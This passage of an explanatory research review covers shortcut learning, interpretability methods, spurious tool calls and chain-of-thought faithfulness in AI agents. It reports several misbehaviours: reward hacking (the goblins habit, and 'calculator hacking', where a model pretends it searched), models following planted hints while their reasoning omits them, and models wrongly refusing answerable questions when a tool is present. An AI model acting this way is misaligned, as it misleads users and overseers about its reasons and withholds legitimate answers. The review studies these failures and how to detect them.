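| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets of directions. Compared with this control, a success rate of 56 percent is less impressive than it looks. The edits to the third layer are more convincing.

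Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network with the same design and found its plan in individual channels, without a probe. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will move right. The network extends planned paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

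When the researchers stopped the 59 channels that store paths from carrying over information from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. To account for the difference in group size, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 percent. Four other networks they trained independently had similar channels.

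Here the same tools provide evidence that the agent acts for the right reasons, because its moves depend on where the boxes would go, which determines whether it solves the puzzle. This evidence shows that the agent plans, but not that its plans rely only on the right features. A network could plan a route to the wrong square if it had learned to recognise targets by an accidental mark. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a symbolic board with no colours or textures, which made such a mistake less likely.

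### Good Pong agents with poor world models

The Sokoban networks learned something like a model of the game without a component designed for it. Other agents have such a component, called a world model, which learns to predict what will happen after each action. These agents train their policies partly or entirely on its predictions.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents of this kind. They then froze each world model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. The table shows the average scores over 20 games.

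| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents won comfortably, but no frozen world model could train a winning policy. The researchers also let a separate Pong agent play inside the models and watched the predicted frames. Balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in some sequences a paddle disappeared or failed to respond.

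This shows that a high score is poor evidence of an accurate world model. The original policies may have succeeded because the model only had to be right about situations close to current play, while new games kept correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models earlier and continuing to train the policies. Of the five agents, two did clearly worse, one did slightly worse, one did not do worse, and one showed no consistent pattern. Each agent in the main comparison came from a single training run.

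Neither measurement shows whether the policy follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, even when its world model loses the ball. A policy could learn to follow the ball from short predictions that are mostly correct, and an agent with a perfect world model could still follow the opponent. Holding the opponent's paddle still would directly test which one the policy follows.

The results also do not contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, because it applies only to agents that do well under many changes, and these agents played one unchanged game.

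### Splitting activity into candidate features

The Sokoban researchers knew which features to look for, and the maze researchers recognised the cheese channels on sight. Many networks are harder to read because each feature is spread over many neurons, which also carry parts of other features. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate the features by learning more directions than the layer has neurons, so that each feature can have its own direction (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026).

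The autoencoder turns the activity *h* into a longer list of numbers *z*, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty for nonzero entries in z)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time. Nobody has to name the features in advance, but a person or another model has to work out afterwards what each one means.

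*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that plays a game with objects of different shapes. It measures how often a named concept, such as a particular shape, is present when a candidate feature is active. In Pong, the ball and the opponent are at matching heights, so this measure, like a probe, would not show which of the two a feature represents.

### Removing a spurious feature

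The best-known attempt to remove a shortcut by editing a network's features involved a text classifier, not an agent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes a method called SHIFT and tests it on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender correlated with profession. A person inspected the features that influenced the classifier, judged which were irrelevant to the task, and set those to zero.

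*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that this almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender when tested on biographies where gender and profession were balanced. It worked as well as removing the 55 features that mattered most for gender, which the researchers could identify only with the balanced data.

SHIFT relies on a person's judgement instead of examples where the shortcut and the task disagree. That judgement may be harder to make when the network controls an agent. For example, someone inspecting a Pong network might keep a feature for the opponent's paddle because it helps with aiming.

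The method has since become a benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves on standard autoencoders for one of the language models it tests. In the version of the benchmark it describes, a new classifier takes the candidate features as input. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also removes gender features and passes the rest directly to its own classifier. Success in these setups shows that the autoencoder has separated gender from profession well enough to repair the new classifier, but not what the language model's own decisions depend on.

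It is also hard to choose how many features to remove. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined several autoencoders and removed the 20 features most related to gender. One way of combining them did worse than the baselines, possibly because it produced more than 20 similar gender features, so some stayed active.

Work on robots has begun more recently. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts a policy's candidate features by whether they occur with clean successes or with a particular kind of failure. This can suggest which features to edit, but a feature might occur with failures without causing them. For example, it might just respond to the sight of an object the robot has already dropped.

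### When the candidate features mislead

Sparse autoencoders can fail to separate correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained them on artificial data with known features and found that, when the level of sparsity was unsuitable, correlated features leaked into one another's directions but uncorrelated features did not. An autoencoder may therefore mix an intended feature with its proxy. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that standard training may encourage the autoencoders themselves to learn shortcuts.

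Simpler methods can also match or outperform sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of language models. In one comparison, from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), probes that used candidate features lost much of their apparent advantage once researchers compared them with better probes on the original activity. In another, researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. Adding a direction calculated from the original activity scored 84.5, and the equivalent autoencoder method scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

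The survey also reports that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights sometimes score about as well on interpretability measures as those trained on real models. A feature that is easy to interpret therefore may not be one the network learned to use.

Removing a single feature may also do very little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight candidate features one at a time in an image classifier. The features marked important parts of the image, but suppressing any one of them never changed the predicted class.

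### Backup pathways

An ablation like this may fail because the network doesn't use the feature, or because another pathway does the same job. The edited CoinRun network still detected many buzzsaws, and the maze network tracked the cheese through at least 11 channels.

Suppose a Pong policy relies only on the opponent's height, which it stores in two units, and uses the larger value. When both hold 100, setting either one to zero changes nothing, so a researcher who tested each unit separately would wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't rely on the opponent. Setting both to zero would reveal the dependence, but a layer of 64 units has 2,016 pairs to try, and testing pairs would still miss the dependence if the layer held more than two copies.

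The backup can also be a different feature. If researchers ablated all of a policy's information about the opponent and it still played well, this would show that the policy can follow the ball, but not that it usually does.

### Edits that create unnatural activity

An edit can also change the action through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from Makelov and others, and a small addition to the imaginary Pong policy shows how it works. Give the policy a spare unit that is always zero in ordinary play, and let it affect the action:

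P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(opponent unit + spare unit − 80)/10)

In ordinary play, the policy still follows only the opponent. Suppose a researcher looks for a direction that carries the ball's height and finds one that mixes the ball unit and the spare unit equally. In a frame with the ball at 100, the researcher replaces the activity along this direction with activity from a frame with the ball at 60. The patch splits the difference of 40 equally between the two units, so the ball unit falls from 100 to 80 and the spare unit from 0 to −20. The opponent is still at 100, but the probability of moving up drops from 0.88 to 0.50.

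The patch turns a difference in an unused unit into a signal in a dormant one, so the policy only appears to use the ball's height.

Autoencoders add another source of error because they never rebuild the activity perfectly. If a researcher replaces *h* with the rebuilt version of an edited list z′, the action may change because of what the autoencoder lost. The survey recommends adding only the intended change to the original activity:

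h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This removes the rebuilding error from the test, but the new activity may still be something the network would never produce.

Researchers can reduce this risk by using values from real inputs, as Mini and colleagues did when they swapped channels between mazes. They also set a number to 5.5 by hand, which is riskier, especially since they chose that value because it worked well in one maze. Taufeeque and colleagues took a different precaution with a Sokoban channel, erasing only its memory of earlier steps rather than setting it to zero, and letting the network recompute it from the current board.

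For the imaginary Pong policy, the researcher could check whether the spare unit ever varies in ordinary play, or patch the two units separately. Moving only the ball on the screen would also expose the mistake, because the spare unit would stay at zero and the probability of moving up would stay at 0.88.

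## Language-model agents that call a tool because of a cue

A language model can act by writing text in a format that other software recognises. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the model writes a search query between two markers, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model can then search again, run a short Python program in the same way, or give its final answer. Each search or Python request is a tool call.

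Because the agent's input is text, a researcher can add or delete a suspected cue without changing any other word. To do this in Pong, researchers had to change the game's memory, and for the networks in the previous section, they had to edit the networks' internal activity.

### Why a needless call goes unpunished

Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If searching doesn't change the answer, the agent gets the same reward however often it searches.

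*Spurious Tool Use* uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts each question eight times, and GRPO makes the text of the better-than-average attempts more likely. Suppose the agent can do a sum unaided but searches the web in three of its eight attempts. If all eight answers are correct, no attempt beats the average and the searches incur no penalty. If one of the five attempts without a search gets the sum wrong, GRPO reinforces the other seven, including the three with a pointless search.

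Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) report in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that tool calls rose by 65 percent during training with this kind of reward. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. The original reward was therefore at least part of the cause.

An agent with a shortcut makes needless tool calls when a particular cue is present. Overuse alone does not establish a shortcut, because an agent might call tools too often whatever the prompt looks like.

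### The same question with and without the cue

To create such a shortcut, *Spurious Tool Use* trained a model on 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 math problems from the DeepMath collection, for which Python is useful. Each training run added one cue to every question of one kind and no cue to the other kind.

None of the six cues affects whether a question needs a tool. Three suggested searching: a source label resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that work from retrieved documents. The other three suggested using code: the header of a Python notebook cell, the line that opens a Python script on Unix computers, and a tag reading "CODE".

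In the runs with a search cue, an agent that searches when it sees a factual question and an agent that searches when it sees the cue make the same calls and earn the same reward. The mathematical problems separate them. The researchers gave the agent each test problem *x* with the cue *c* and without it, and calculated

ΔTool = P(call | x, c) − P(call | x)

averaged over the problems. This is the agent's reliance on the cue. Their definition of a spurious tool call adds a second condition, that the tool gives no advantage on the question:

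P(correct | x, tool) ≤ P(correct | x, any other choice)

Without this condition, a cue that prompted useful searches would also count as a fault.

The table shows the results for the three search cues. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems that the agents had not trained on. Figures are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Cue and test | Searches with cue | Searches without | Difference | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
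|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label, GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | +39.2 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Web-index label, DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | +19.9 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Answer tags, GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | +9.5 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| Answer tags, DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | +21.7 | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| "REFERENCE", GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | +20.1 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| "REFERENCE", DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | +7.7 | 56.4 | 57.8 |

Agents trained on the same questions without a cue hardly reacted when the researchers added one to the test. Their differences ranged from −0.3 to +1.8 points, so almost all of the effect in the table came from training with the cue.

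The code cues had much smaller effects. The largest rise in needless Python calls on factual questions was 5.2 points, for the line that opens a Python script. This overstates what the agent learned, because the same line also raised Python calls by 4.1 points in an agent that had never seen it in training, and by 3.4 points in the model before any of this training. The model may already have linked that line to Python from the code it had read. Subtracting the effect on an agent trained without the cue leaves 1.1 points for the script line and 37.8 points for the web-index label on GSM8K.

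### Skill with the tool and the meaning of the cue

*Spurious Tool Use* proposes that such a shortcut requires an agent that has learned to use the tool well and a cue that matches the tool in meaning. Over 30 training updates, the agent learned to search, and its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to about 75 percent. It made little progress in mathematics, with accuracy on DeepMath staying between 45 and 50 percent.

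The researchers then swapped the cues, attaching the code cues to the factual questions and the search cues to the math problems. The table shows the largest percentage-point rise in needless calls for each combination.

| | Cue attached to factual questions (needless searches) | Cue attached to mathematical problems (needless Python calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Search cues | +39.2 | +2.2 |
| Code cues | +3.5 | +5.2 |

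The left column is good evidence that meaning matters, because both rows use the same questions and tool and differ only in the cue.

The claim about skill has weaker support. Search cues had little effect on mathematical problems, but the cue also did not match the tool there, which alone could explain the result. The remaining comparison is between search cues on factual questions and code cues on mathematical problems. The cue matches the tool in both cases, but the tools, questions and cues all differ, and any of these differences could explain the result.

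Whether a shortcut forms may also depend on how much training changes the agent's behaviour, rather than on the agent's skill. Training raised the model's accuracy on the factual test questions from about a quarter to more than half, while its accuracy on DeepMath went from 58 percent to 56 percent. If the amount of change matters, an agent that already used Python well would be safe from this shortcut because it would have little left to learn, whereas if skill matters, that agent should be especially vulnerable. Testing such an agent would distinguish the two explanations, as would training on easier mathematics until the agent improved.

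The experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters, one training run for each condition, and only about two passes through the 1,000 questions. The researchers limit their finding to the conditions they tested, but suggest that agents may become more susceptible as they get better at using a tool. Suau and colleagues' maze agents picked up their shortcut as they settled into a successful routine, though that shortcut came from the agents' own habits. The suggestion is a reasonable hypothesis for language-model agents, but nobody has tested it by varying skill alone.

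Studies outside this small setting have also found that wording influences tool choice. *BiasBusters* (2025) edited the names and descriptions of tools that do the same job. Models chose among them mainly by the meaning of the description, and changing the name alone had no consistent effect. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits to a tool's description increased the tool's use more than tenfold. These cues are in the list of tools rather than the user's question, but a policy that follows them can also choose a tool for reasons unrelated to how well it does the job.

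### When the cue is less reliable

In the main experiment, the cue never appeared on a math problem during training. With the answer tags as the cue, the researchers also varied the share of cued training questions that needed a search.

| Cued questions that call for a search | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
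| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely vanishes somewhere between 80 and 70 percent, which looks like a threshold. The estimate of its position comes from two training runs with a single cue, and the researchers leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training.

The shortcut persisted even at 80 percent, when one cued question in five was a mathematical problem. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents pursue the wrong goal much less often. The settings are too different to compare directly, but a difference in rewards may explain the results. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, whereas a needless search may not lower the reward at all, so the exceptions give the agent little incentive to abandon the cue.

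### When needless calls are not harmless

An agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The effect of the web-index label comes close to this. The label raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

With the answer tags, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4 to 81.6 percent. The same instruction cost the model only one point before training, so the loss came mostly from what the agent had learned. But searches rose by just 9.5 points, far less than with the web-index label, so searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agent may have learned to treat a tagged problem like a factual question in other ways too, for instance by doing less working before it answers. Counting tool calls would not reveal that. (On DeepMath, the tags cost 8.6 points, but they also cost 5.2 points for an agent trained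 without them, so much of that loss has nothing to do with the shortcut.)

Having a tool available can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although the model called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases. Without a tool, the model could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

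The models apparently treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what they were allowed to answer. The effect varies greatly between models, since Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available. None of the six is among the leading models of late 2026, and Paturi and colleagues did not study how the models came to behave this way. Still, the result shows that a test for shortcuts should compare answers as well as tool calls.

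### A penalty for needless calls

The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* gives the agent feedback on each call. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the tool and what the agent sent to it, and judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each call it considers needless costs the agent 0.5:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of needless calls)

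A correct answer with one needless search now earns 0.5, and with two it earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer without any.

After training with this penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3 percent of the mathematical tests, with or without the cue. Accuracy on GSM8K with the cue present rose to about 92 percent for all three cues, compared with 82 to 86 percent without the penalty.

These results cover only mathematical problems, where the right number of searches is close to zero. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on them. Ruling this out would require data on how often the repaired agents search on factual questions and how many of those questions they get right.

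The judge's mistakes could push an agent in that direction. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 80 percent, a gain of 0.4. If the judge wrongly labels the search needless, the agent loses 0.5 and does better by guessing. If the judge makes this mistake only 20 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.1, so searching is still better than guessing.

Such mistakes are plausible because a small model may have to look up a fact that a large model remembers. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instead measures a model's need for a tool by how well it does without the tool. Where a model already did well, calling the tool made the result worse in 32 percent of cases. Zeng and colleagues likewise base their efficiency reward on repeated attempts by the model itself.

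Instructions are an easier remedy but an imprecise one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use also suppress calls on hard tasks that need them. Paturi and colleagues recovered up to 45.6 percentage points of accuracy with a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope, but the models then used the tool less on some questions that required it. Rewarding useful calls has limits too. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), an agent trained this way made necessary calls and used their results 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for another agent. Choosing the wrong tool was still the most common failure.

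### Shortcuts inherited from a reward model

A judge that supplies the reward can have shortcuts of its own. Many language models learn from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Writing R for its score, the usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If people tend to prefer thorough answers and these tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A policy trained to maximise that score will then write longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. This is reward hacking by the policy, which exploits a shortcut the reward model has learned. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that can sway reward models, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

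Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measure this sensitivity in *DynaCF* with counterfactual edits. They change the presentation of the answer that people preferred, for example by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. They leave the other answer unchanged, then record how far the margin between the two scores moves and whether the preference flips.

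Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 1.5, a margin of 0.5. If removing the bullet points from the preferred answer lowers its score to 1.2, the margin falls by 0.8 to −0.3, and the model now scores the other answer higher. Liu and colleagues give such pairs less weight in training, with a minimum weight of 0.1, and keep recalculating the weights as the reward model changes. When they calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the result was worse than with no reweighting.

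Their method raised accuracy on the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style tends to favour the worse answer, from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a smaller reward model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for a larger one. Guessing would score 50 percent, so even the improved models were not good at ignoring style. An edit may remove something useful along with the padding, and then a lower score is justified. For ordinary conversation, the researchers' automatic check requires an edited answer to share only 55 percent of its words or word fragments with the original. The researchers did not train any policies with these reward models, so the experiment does not show how much of the shortcut a policy would inherit.

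OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where a policy learned its reward's bias. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers with the creature words higher than other answers to the same task in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company examined.

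The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied. As mentions of creatures rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests that later training on the models' own outputs reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

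The comparison leaves some doubt about what raised the reward. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. Replacing only the creature word and rescoring the answer, as in Liu and colleagues' test, would isolate the word's effect.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues found this in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, about 21 times the rate they had forecast by having the model answer earlier users' conversations. They attribute most of the forecast error to differences between the test software and the deployed system, so a test of tool use may mislead if its tools work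 differently from the real ones. They classify the behaviour as reward hacking but do not identify the reward behind it. A reward that favoured answers with signs of research could produce it, and scoring the same answer with and without the browser call would test that explanation.

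## What agents say about their own reasons

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. An agent's stated reason for searching the web, for example, is a self-report, like a person's account of why they bought a particular car. It may be accurate, but it needs to be checked against other evidence.

The network generates its reasoning the same way as its answer, by predicting one word or word fragment after another. That process doesn't require the reasoning to mention the features that the action depends on. Researchers test whether the reasoning mentions them mainly by changing the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes accordingly.

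### Planting a hint

The first test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line of metadata that lists that option as the answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

If the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention the hint, the text omits something the answer depended on. Similarly, an agent that searches because of a web-index label would pass this test only if its text mentioned the label. A sentence about needing more information would not be enough.

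The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they found that models justified their answers without acknowledging a biasing feature that had influenced those answers.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For at least some hints, the models usually didn't mention what had influenced them. Later papers differ on how often the models acknowledged the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports as little as 25 percent of the time for some types of hint, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports less than 20 percent.

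### Results for newer models

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 60 hard science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Without this filter, a model might follow the hint because it didn't know the answer.

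A model will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance, so the researchers subtract a baseline:

Δ = (share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it) − (share where it picks that option with no hint)

For example, suppose a model picks the option 5 times in 100 without a hint and 50 times in 100 with one, and its text doesn't mention the hint in 30 of those 50 cases. Then Δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

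With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not always the least likely to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but mentioned them about as often as the average model. GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number but was the least likely to mention them.

The researchers also tried hints that the model had to work out, such as a modular-arithmetic problem whose result identified the option. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that if the calculation is too long for a single pass through the network, the model has to write down the steps and so can't follow the hint silently. The results mostly agree with this argument, since Δ was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always said so.

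A model might also ignore a complex hint because it can't solve the hint, or because having to reason about the hint makes it less willing to follow it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Models also differ in what they have to write down. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A calculation that one model has to write out may therefore not appear in the written reasoning of a more capable one.

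Models often mentioned complex hints even when they could have solved them silently. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that training has made this a habit. If so, further training could remove it.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

In most of these experiments, the hint is in the user's message, but an agent also reads emails, web pages and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and then asking about a related issue, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The information was either in the user's message or in a tool result, with identical wording.

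Their test is stricter than checking for a mention. A text can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without ever stating that it is tailoring the answer to the user. Gema and colleagues count only texts that state this decision. If F is the share of answers that match the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then

share that match without stating the decision = F × (1 − V)

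V was lower for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, by 0.08 to 0.77. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 0.07.

Between 43 and 58 percent of answers matched the preference, depending on the condition. Each issue had two sides, so some answers may have matched by coincidence, in which case the model had no decision to report. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the information. Coincidence also wouldn't easily explain the gap, because the wording was the same in both places.

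*Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would never learn about the hint. Such figures also depend on the grader. In the same paper, one automatic method rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful, and another rated 82.6 percent.

### Editing the reasoning

The second test changes the model's reasoning but not the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* explains that Lanham and colleagues introduced two versions in 2023. One makes the model answer before it has finished reasoning, and the other removes steps. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the missing reasoning.

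Researchers can also transplant reasoning from one decision to another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the first part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different action. With about 90 percent of the reasoning transplanted, the agent's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9 percent of 396 pairs. In control pairs, where both decisions had led to the same action, the figure was 98.5 percent. The reasoning therefore strongly affected the action, but the prompt also had some influence.

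*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that an agent's action follows the conclusions and plan in its written reasoning, whether or not these still fit the facts stated there. In the study, agents had to move files, some of which were locked. Changing only the sentences about the lock in an agent's reasoning changed its move in just one pair of cases. A reader who checked only the stated facts could therefore miss the part of the reasoning that determined the action.

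An agent can pass this second test and fail the first. Suppose a hint points to option C, and the agent writes a plausible but wrong derivation of C before answering C. If editing the derivation changes the answer, the answer depends on the derivation. But the derivation leaves out the hint that led the agent to C.

Dhoot and colleagues saw this pattern in OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from several training stages. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about them. It often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints but mentioned them less often. It tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

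### When to speak and when to stay silent

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) combines edits to an agent's reasoning with probes of its network's internal activity. The agent, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. Speaking is the right choice at about 13 percent of the points, for instance when there is a factual error to correct.

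When a model decided without written reasoning, it spoke at 98.9 percent of the points where it should have stayed silent. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, this fell to 23.2 percent, but the share of missed opportunities to speak rose from 2.6 to 57.9 percent. Asking for reasons produced a very different policy, so those reasons can't explain what the model does without them.

This complicates the editing test. Disrupting the reasoning pushes the model back towards speaking almost every time, whatever the text contained. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7 percent of decisions changed, but when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 percent changed. The first figure therefore doesn't establish that the agent relied on the missing half. Only the difference of 12.6 percentage points shows the effect of the half they kept.

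Mendi and Bent used probes to test whether the agent had already decided to speak or stay silent before it began to write. They scored each probe on how well it ranked the cases where the agent would speak above those where it would stay silent, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, it scored 0.976. For a version of the agent trained to decide without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 at the start.

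The reasoning version therefore didn't seem to be justifying a decision it had already made. But this result comes from short, reconstructed conversations, and full conversations showed a modest early signal. The high score at the end is also limited evidence, because the text may already have stated the decision by then and the probe could be detecting that.

### Comparing stated reasons with probes

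The researchers then looked at the agent's reason for speaking. The dataset assigns each conversation one of five reasons, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. GPT-5 labelled the reason given in the agent's text, and a probe predicted a reason from the network's activity. The most useful cases are those where the text and the dataset give different reasons. The table shows how often the probe matched the text and how often it matched the dataset, for the original agent and for two versions trained by reinforcement learning.

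| Agent | Before reasoning: dataset's reason | Before reasoning: stated reason | After reasoning: dataset's reason | After reasoning: stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 25.8% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | 20.2% | 51.2% | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| Also rewarded for depending on its reasoning | 36.6% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 39.0% |

The probe matched the original agent's stated reason better only after the agent had written it. Mendi and Bent conclude that the agent constructs its explanation as it reasons, and that a probe used afterwards may only recover what the agent has already written. The third agent shows the same pattern, but the second agent's probe matched the stated reason equally often before and after. Neither comparison for the second agent was statistically clear.

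The labels are also unreliable. Two people who labelled 120 of the texts agreed only 38.3 percent of the time. Comparing a text with a probe can't establish much if readers can't agree on which reason the text gives.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

The third agent in the table came from an attempt to train faithfulness directly. Its reward was

reward = (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

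where dep is 1 if the agent's decision after its complete reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision thus earns 1.3 if the rest of the reasoning changed it and 1 if it did not.

The bonus didn't make the agent depend more on what it wrote. One likely reason is that the reward had no filler control, so an agent could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning rather than its content. It could also earn it by leaving its conclusion until the end.

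Mendi and Bent trained three agents with each reward. The table shows how much each agent depended on the content of its reasoning, in percentage points, as measured with the filler control. The original agent scored 12.6 points.

| Training run | Rewarded for correct decisions | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Second | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Third | 11.0 | 6.3 |

Training only the second pair would have suggested that the bonus raises dependence by 18 points, and training only the third that it lowers it by almost 5. Testing each agent on more conversations wouldn't help, because the variation comes from training. The researchers therefore warn against comparing rewards using one training run each. Even three runs per reward are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the bonus.

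### A puzzle solved with the wrong description

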